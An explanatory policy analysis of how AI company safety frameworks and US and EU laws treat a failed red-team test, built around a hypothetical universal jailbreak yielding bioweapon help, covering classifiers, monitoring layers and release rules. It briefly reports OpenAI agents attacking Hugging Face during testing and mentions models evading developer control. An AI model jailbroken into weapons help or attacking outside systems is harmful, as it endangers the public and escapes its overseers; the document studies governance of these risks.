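Anthropic's policy has the most detailed reporting requirements but, as written, the weakest requirement to withhold a model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all forbid releasing a model that the company itself judges too risky, and xAI sets a numerical threshold for release.

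### How Anthropic loosened its pass requirement

Anthropic's 2023 clause barred deployment of an ASL-3 model unless world-class experts failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the requirement of "passing intensive red-teaming" for any system open to the general public. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic replaced the requirement with access controls and monitoring, although the 2023 measures had also covered internal use.

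Anthropic also changed how it would decide whether a model needed these safeguards. It had previously specified its capability tests in advance, but now required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required safeguards to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information from any generally accessible systems" if that information would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophic harm, relative to other available tools.

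This criterion is still about outcomes, but each part is easier to meet than the 2023 wording. The model has to withstand realistic attackers instead of the best experts available, and it fails only if those attackers succeed consistently. The baseline is "other available tools", and the wording no longer explicitly excludes rival companies' models, as Anthropic's did in 2023.

Red-teaming was only one of several criteria. Anthropic also had to map the threats, build layers of defence, monitor use and show that it could fix a breach before it did much harm. Its plans from October 2024 describe four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of completed answers, and a procedure for detecting and fixing jailbreaks. A tester who gets through one layer has not necessarily defeated the others.

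If the invented specialist finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours and it reliably produces accurate, detailed answers, the deployment fails under the 2023 clause. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could argue that few real attackers have her skill and patience, and that its monitoring would catch the rest in time. That argument would be weak if the method were easy to copy, and without a good argument the safeguards would not meet the standard. Anthropic could then approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it had none, it would have to withdraw the model and offer a less capable one.

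The only change from version 2.1 to version 2.2 was to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic argued that the threat from biological and chemical weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this happen. By that reasoning, resistance to jailbreaks was the most important protection in the whole standard.

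The looser wording made compliance harder for outsiders to check, because it replaced a precise rule with a judgement. After a year under the first version, Anthropic reported four small failures to follow it. For example, one set of evaluations was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic could measure the delay because the policy specified an interval of three months, which version 2.0 lengthened to six. There is no similar way to measure how far a company fell short of "highly unlikely".

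### What version 3 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not provide the safeguards a model's abilities required. The new version replaces that commitment with the company's own plans and industry recommendations that it does not promise to follow if other companies do not.

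Anthropic has turned red-teaming from a deployment gate into routine evaluation for models that could help with known chemical or biological weapons. Its plan for these models lists red-teaming, along with bug bounties and threat intelligence, as a measure "for continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". Experts may attack the same product as before, but none of their findings has a fixed consequence.

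The one remaining minimum is that the classifiers must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, so a test showing a clear decline would put the company in breach of its plan. That minimum is not very high, because bounty participants found universal jailbreaks in a system with the original two-classifier design. A new system could do equally badly and still meet it.

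Anthropic also dropped its promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Under version 3.4, they share their decision with both bodies promptly after approving a risk report, except in the marginal-risk cases that need both bodies' prior approval.

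In return, Anthropic promised to explain its decisions much more fully. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Each report gives the evidence on dangerous abilities, the safeguards, the absolute risk that remains after them, and any departure from the practices in the previous report. Anthropic then makes a risk-benefit determination, in which it must explain whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text and can raise concerns if the public version leaves out something important. Anthropic also has a reporting channel that protects them from retaliation.

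Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. Each report covers its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date might not be covered by one until about seven months after its release. Anthropic partly closes this gap by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

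Outside reviewers get the report even later. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, and the models it covers may have been on sale for months. Anthropic wants the outside review to happen before the board's, and may later require this.

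The Trust approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example. METR had extensive access to private data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but it thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold already. It published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, so the disagreement could inform Anthropic's next decision but not the one under review.

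Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its main procedures and explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic tested a model, wrote the report and obtained the right signatures, without judging whether experts could still get weapons advice from the model.

Anthropic moved some of the ambition into its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of these goals, matching its bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had compared an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Stronger attackers should make Anthropic's tests harder to pass, but the goal attached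 no penalty to a product that they defeat.

### When Anthropic must still delay

A firm duty to delay survives in an appendix to version 3.4, in two scenarios.

The first applies when Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

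The second applies when every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does.

Suppose instead that Anthropic and one rival are equally advanced and the rival's safeguards are poor. Neither duty applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and its competitor is not safe. Anthropic would have no obligation to hold back its model, even though releasing it would give attackers a second dangerous model to choose from. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, and since version 3.1 the policy has explicitly stated that it is free to pause.

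Both duties also depend on a threshold that has little to do with weapons. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. This happens if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from larger computers and better methods combined, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

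A model could therefore give a biology student excellent help with a weapon and fail every expert test, yet the appendix would not apply if the model could not speed up AI research enough. Anthropic would have to follow its ASL-3 plan and justify the risk, but it would not automatically have to delay the release.

Above the threshold, expert red-teaming can again have some effect on release, and this is the closest version 3.4 comes to the 2023 clause. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends having a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. If Anthropic were clearly ahead and its experts could jailbreak the model at will, it could hardly make that argument and would have to delay.

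In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

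The duty to delay depends largely on whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and the November determination makes that easier to argue. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, which would be hard to get because its competitors are secretive and have similar resources. Most likely, Anthropic will pass the technical threshold but the first scenario still will not apply.

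The policy may change again. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was considering an update to keep people in charge of developing its models. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company adopted a rule on 30 November that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on its successors. This gives testers time, but the wait has a fixed length and nothing depends on what they find.

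Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. The company's leaders chose this delay, which resembles a release condition, but no clause described above required it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes such measures as voluntary first steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

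### OpenAI: from a score to a judgement

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) came close to making release depend on test results. Staff graded each model's risk from low to critical in four areas, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower. Successful attacks on the safeguards could raise that grade and block the release, although OpenAI did its own grading.

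The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before they are deployed, and Critical models also need them during development.

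As a result, OpenAI no longer has a fixed cut-off or a grade that outsiders can compare between models. It also stopped tracking persuasion as one of its areas of catastrophic danger. Its account of the evidence is clearer, though, because staff now write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The second report describes the routes to harm, how the safeguards block them, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains.

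Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's safety leaders, which recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides, and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board oversees the process and can reverse the decision. The chain of authority is clearer than Anthropic's was in 2023, but the people with the most safety expertise only advise.

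Under OpenAI's policy, the invented 40-hour jailbreak would go into the safeguards report. The Safety Advisory Group might conclude that account bans and monitoring would stop most people from using it, and recommend release. If the group instead concluded that the remaining risk was too high, and the chief executive agreed, OpenAI's own rule would forbid deployment. So the findings can block a release, but the decision depends on the leadership's view of all the safeguards together, and an expert's success is one piece of evidence for that view.

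In 2026 OpenAI added requirements for safety cases and reviews at separate stages of a model's development. Stage reviews address harm that a model could do before release, which a rule about public release cannot prevent. In July, for example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. For misuse by the public, the effect of the new requirements depends on what reviewers must do when an expert attack succeeds. If they must reject the safety case, OpenAI has restored something like its 2023 cut-off, but if they may accept the case with an explanation, the successful attack remains evidence for them to weigh.

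### Google DeepMind: an adequate safety case

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, described several levels of protection for deployed models. At one level, the company would set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be, and would deploy the model only after showing through red-teaming that they met it. This condition is close to Anthropic's clause from the previous year.

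The 2025 versions replaced it with a safety case. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, staff develop safeguards and test them with automated evaluations, red-teaming and research on likely attackers. They then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body must find that argument adequate before the model's general release. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended such reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities, and added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks.

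A safety case can cover factors that no red-team exercise measures, such as how many people are likely to try to misuse the model and how quickly the company can respond, but Google DeepMind gave up the separate robustness target in exchange. After the 40-hour jailbreak, the governance body could refuse the release, ask for repairs or accept an argument that other measures make up for the weakness. The body has to give some approval before release, which is more than version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires for an ordinary release. But it has as much discretion in interpreting "adequate" as OpenAI has in interpreting "sufficiently".

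### Meta and xAI

Meta's 2025 framework sets unusually clear consequences for two levels of risk. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios the framework lists, Meta classifies the risk as high and will not release the model until it has reduced the risk to moderate. If the model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, Meta classifies the risk as critical and stops development. These rules matter more for Meta than for the other companies because Meta has often released model weights, which it cannot take back.

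An expert's jailbreak would inform the risk assessment but not determine it. If Meta released the model's weights, jailbreaking might not be the most relevant test, and Meta would have to rely mainly on what the model can do without safeguards.

xAI has the most precise criterion. Its framework of August 2025 allows deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. Anyone who runs the benchmark gets a number, and nobody has to interpret "significantly". But a low average can hide a method that works every time. If a specialist finds a universal jailbreak that the benchmark does not include, the measured rate stays the same and the model still passes. Even the permitted rate is generous to an attacker who can keep trying. xAI also allows that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risk a benchmark shows, for instance if it would help defenders of computer networks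 more than attackers.

### What a rival's release permits

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy went further than the 2023 exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

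Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required strong safeguards unless Anthropic changed them in response to a rival. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, fairly points out that readers who saw the earlier policy as unbreakable had overlooked such language. In version 3.4, however, a comparison with rivals can form part of the ordinary case for going ahead. Anthropic may argue that its systems' risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

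OpenAI's 2025 clause applies when another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

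Google DeepMind's wording is broader. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition applies without any particular release triggering it, and Google DeepMind did not promise to stay ahead of the least careful company. Meta's baseline has a similar effect. If a rival has already published a model that gives the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the scenario, so a risk that would have been critical may be classed lower.

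OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of these, but its promise to remain more protective than a rival is weak if the rival is careless. Suppose experts need seven hours to break OpenAI's product and ten minutes to break the rival's. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until experts needed an hour, and its product would still take six times as long to break as the rival's. The requirement not to meaningfully raise the overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement.

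In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic does not promise to delay a release while it catches up.

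## What do laws require, testing or withholding?

A company can rewrite its own policy, but it has to obey a statute until legislators change it. Laws on the most capable AI models can require a developer to test a model, report the results, follow its published safety policy, or withhold a model that fails. As of December 2026, the main American laws go as far as requiring developers to follow their published policies, but don't require them to withhold a model that fails. The European Union goes further, with a voluntary code on when a developer may proceed and a regulator that can order a model off the market.

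### The EU's duty to test

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". *Recital 114* (European Commission), one of the recitals that help courts interpret the articles, calls for evaluation particularly before a model first goes on the market, and for internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

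A developer meets the EU AI Act's duty to test by attacking its model and documenting the results. Article 55 separately requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, so it cannot just record a serious jailbreak and do nothing about it. But the Act does not set a test result that the model must achieve or specify how much risk may remain at release.

### The Code of Practice and the decision to proceed

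The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills some of that gap. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market. They identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

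In Commitment 4, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to using this assessment to decide "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using the model. Under Measure 4.2, they will proceed only if they have found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The commitment is broader than a rule about public release because it covers development and use as well as sale.

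This is a condition for deployment, but the developer decides what counts as passing. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers in its safety framework, explains why they are appropriate, and applies them with a safety margin. One company could class the risk as unacceptable if there is a single universal jailbreak in biology, while another could require evidence that many real attackers would succeed. If red-teamers reported one such jailbreak, the first company would have to withhold its model, but the second might not.

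Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework containing these criteria within five business days of confirming it, and every update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. According to the law firm BCLP, they must also send the office a report on the model before placing it on the market. An official could therefore see that a company had softened its criteria a week after a failed test, although the Code does not require the office to approve the model.

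The Code also calls for independent external evaluators in addition to the developer's own testers, with two exceptions. A developer can skip external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators' findings are evidence for that decision, but the evaluators cannot veto it.

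The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, but it can propose another way of doing so and has not promised to follow Measure 4.2.

### What the Commission can enforce since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines run up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

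The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model matters more to red-teaming than its power to impose fines. If the Commission's experts broke a model's safeguards and got serious help with a weapon, the Commission could order the company to stop offering the model in the EU. However, the Act does not require the Commission to do so, and developers do not need its permission to launch. A dangerous model could therefore be on sale for weeks while officials gathered evidence, and a recall would achieve little if the developer had published the weights.

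### California makes developers keep their own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, and reviews the results when deciding whether to deploy.

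The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident could involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

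SB 53 therefore makes a company's voluntary framework legally binding without specifying what it should contain. A company whose framework forbids release until experts fail to break the model would violate the law by releasing it sooner. But if the framework treats red-teaming as one input to the chief executive's decision, the company can comply by giving the chief executive the findings. This gives companies that want to limit their legal exposure a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

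Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, takes this as evidence that a company can submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin says the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. That may be a good reason to have two documents, but having two means that a breach of the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of California law.

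A developer can also change its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. So a company whose model failed an expert test could loosen its release rule, deploy the model, and explain the change a few weeks later. The law would still ban it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the smallest revenue that brings a company under the main duties.

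A jailbreak found in testing is also not a critical safety incident, which a company must report to the state. Those incidents mostly involve actual harm, such as deaths after a theft of model weights. The public would learn of the failed test from the summary published with the model, which need not include enough detail for an outsider to judge how serious the failure was.

METR (2025) prepared a template framework that marks which items derive from SB 53. Following the EU Code, the template has companies compare test results with risk tiers before deciding whether to release a model. A company could use one document for both regimes, and California could then enforce the release criterion the company wrote for the EU Code.

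### The ban New York removed

New York came close to imposing a duty to withhold. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by criminal conduct of a model acting with little human involvement. The bill also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

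The developer would still have made the first judgement, since no agency had to approve a release. But if the state sued, a court could have ruled that judgement wrong, even if the company's framework allowed the release. Company records showing that an expert had found a universal jailbreak before launch would have been strong evidence. The company could still have disputed whether the risk was "unreasonable", a word as open to interpretation as "significantly" in Anthropic's 2023 clause, but the court would have decided.

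Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's approach.

| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty before release | Do not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose risk assessments |
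| Who sets the standard | The statute, as courts would interpret it | Mainly the developer, in its framework |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The final law is stricter than California's in one respect. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline helps officials respond to harm, but it doesn't require anyone to act on a red team's warning before the model goes on sale.

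Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with SB 53 and RAISE as transparency legislation, which he says requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He supported all three but now considers that approach insufficient.

### Federal orders and voluntary agreements

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed companies developing the most powerful models to tell the US government how those models had performed in red-teaming and what they had done to improve the results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company whose model failed had to report the failure but could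 then release the model. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security is voluntary for developers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that it directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. If the developer agrees, officials may therefore see a model earlier than Biden's order guaranteed, but they can only advise the developer.

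CAISI's testing agreements work the same way. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. They gave government testers access to major new models before and after release, and provided for feedback on possible safety improvements. A company that ignored CAISI's advice would risk embarrassment and perhaps its relationship with the agency, but the agreements do not let CAISI stop a launch.

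In September 2026 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. A signatory that launched a profitable model despite a failed test would face no penalty under the accord.

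### The bills before Congress in December 2026

The main bipartisan bill on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), follows the state laws. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the bill would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. None of these duties requires withholding a model that fails.

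As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let more protective state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Which version passes could determine whether a state may revive New York's ban.

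The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A failed pre-release test would not trigger these powers, because Broadband Breakfast notes that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A company offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which is impossible if the model is new and still awaiting release.

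The American AI Security Act comes closest to a federal deployment gate. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for this review and could extend that by another 30.

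MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. That is a good reason to involve the NSA in tests that need secret information about weapons or hacking, but having clearances does not mean the agency has enough staff to finish on time.

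Senate negotiators have discussed a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a September Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. They would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations until a federal review process was running. The pause would apply even to a model that passed every expert test. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

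None of these bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January will need reintroducing. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, writes that a bill needs 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster and 67 to override a veto, so supporters would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. A veto seems likely, given the administration's record. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House used that word for a Utah bill that mainly required safety plans and incident reports. The bill died in the state senate.

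### Should government be able to block a release?

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating AI models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or deter deployment if it concluded from their assessment that a model posed "unacceptable risks". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

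Anthropic has since described the bar for blocking in several ways. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its page on the framework published with the June essay, refers to "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers is much narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's report that the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill's list does not include automated research, the fourth danger in the June essay.

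"Imminent" could exclude most of what expert red-teaming finds. The model in the earlier invented example led to one attack every fifty years, killing 10,000 people. That risk is foreseeable and far above the 50-person line, but the chance of an attack in the first year is only about 2 per cent. A government lawyer might struggle to call that imminent, though a regulator applying the June wording could easily call it unacceptable. Unless the final text defined "imminent" to include a standing risk like this, a universal jailbreak for biological weapons might not be enough to block a release.

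The draft would require independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and to report any imminent risk on the list within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But Calvin objected that the draft set an enormously high bar for blocking a model while overriding significant parts of state law. According to thezvi, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

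In his November essay, Amodei moves back towards a broader government power. As InfoCom summarises it, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. That condition resembles Anthropic's 2023 policy, except that the state would enforce it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that Amodei suggested a federal centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, could decide when a pause was warranted. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

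Critics disagree about whether such a power would be too strong or too weak. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that the regulator would be a single point of failure, and that companies with large legal teams would write the rules to keep newcomers out. The first worry is serious, since officials could use a vague safety standard to punish a company they disliked. To address it, Amodei proposed in June to confine the power to the four listed dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Publishing the criterion for passing would also help, because a company could then show a court that it had met it. The worry about newcomers is weaker if the rules apply only to very expensive models, though it would grow if the threshold stayed fixed while training became cheaper.

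Amodei himself raises the objection that regulators often lack the knowledge to make complicated trade-offs, and that nobody can easily foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them. For these reasons he favoured transparency in 2023 and 2024, but he believes the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have since settled the matter. They do settle much of it for cybersecurity, but for biology he wrote only that the risks "may soon follow", and the laboratory trial described earlier was too small to show whether models help novices much. A government that blocked a model on biological grounds today would have to rely on expert judgement and estimates with wide error margins.

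Trump objects that strict rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. Amodei replies that tighter export controls on chips would preserve enough of a lead for developers to take more care. His argument therefore depends on a second policy, which Congress has not yet secured.

thezvi doubts that mandatory testing and auditing would constrain developers much, since the leading companies already test their models and a determined company could game a required risk report. This doubt applies directly to red-teaming. A law that ordered developers to hire experts but did not specify what result would stop a release would repeat the White House commitments of 2023 and add penalties only for skipping the test, not for failing it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar calls for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

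### One failed test under each regime

Suppose the developer in the invented example is large enough for all these laws to apply and plans to release its model on 1 June 2027. In May, its specialist finds the universal jailbreak, which reliably gets the model to give accurate, detailed help with a biological weapon, and the developer does not repair the safeguards. The table treats the pending proposals as if they had become law in the form reported.

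| Regime | What the failed test compels | Can the developer still release on 1 June? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document the test; assess and reduce the risk | No automatic ban, but the Commission could restrict or recall the model |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Judge the result against the company's own criteria | Only if the company finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Follow the published framework; summarise the assessment at release | Yes, unless the framework forbids it |
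| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 text (never in force) | Withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2027 text | Follow and disclose, much as in California | Yes, unless the framework forbids it |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | Report the result to the government | Yes |
| Trump's 2026 order, CAISI agreements and White House accord | No withholding | Yes |
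| American AI Security Act (pending) | Tell the NSA about the safety tests; carry out its recommendations | Generally not until it has done so, unless the NSA misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced) | Evaluators report the risk if they judge it imminent | Yes, unless the government blocks it |

If a developer's published framework forbids releasing a model after red-teamers find a jailbreak, California and New York could penalise the developer for releasing it anyway. If the framework only requires the developer to consider the finding, the developer can record the jailbreak, explain its decision and launch on schedule in both states.

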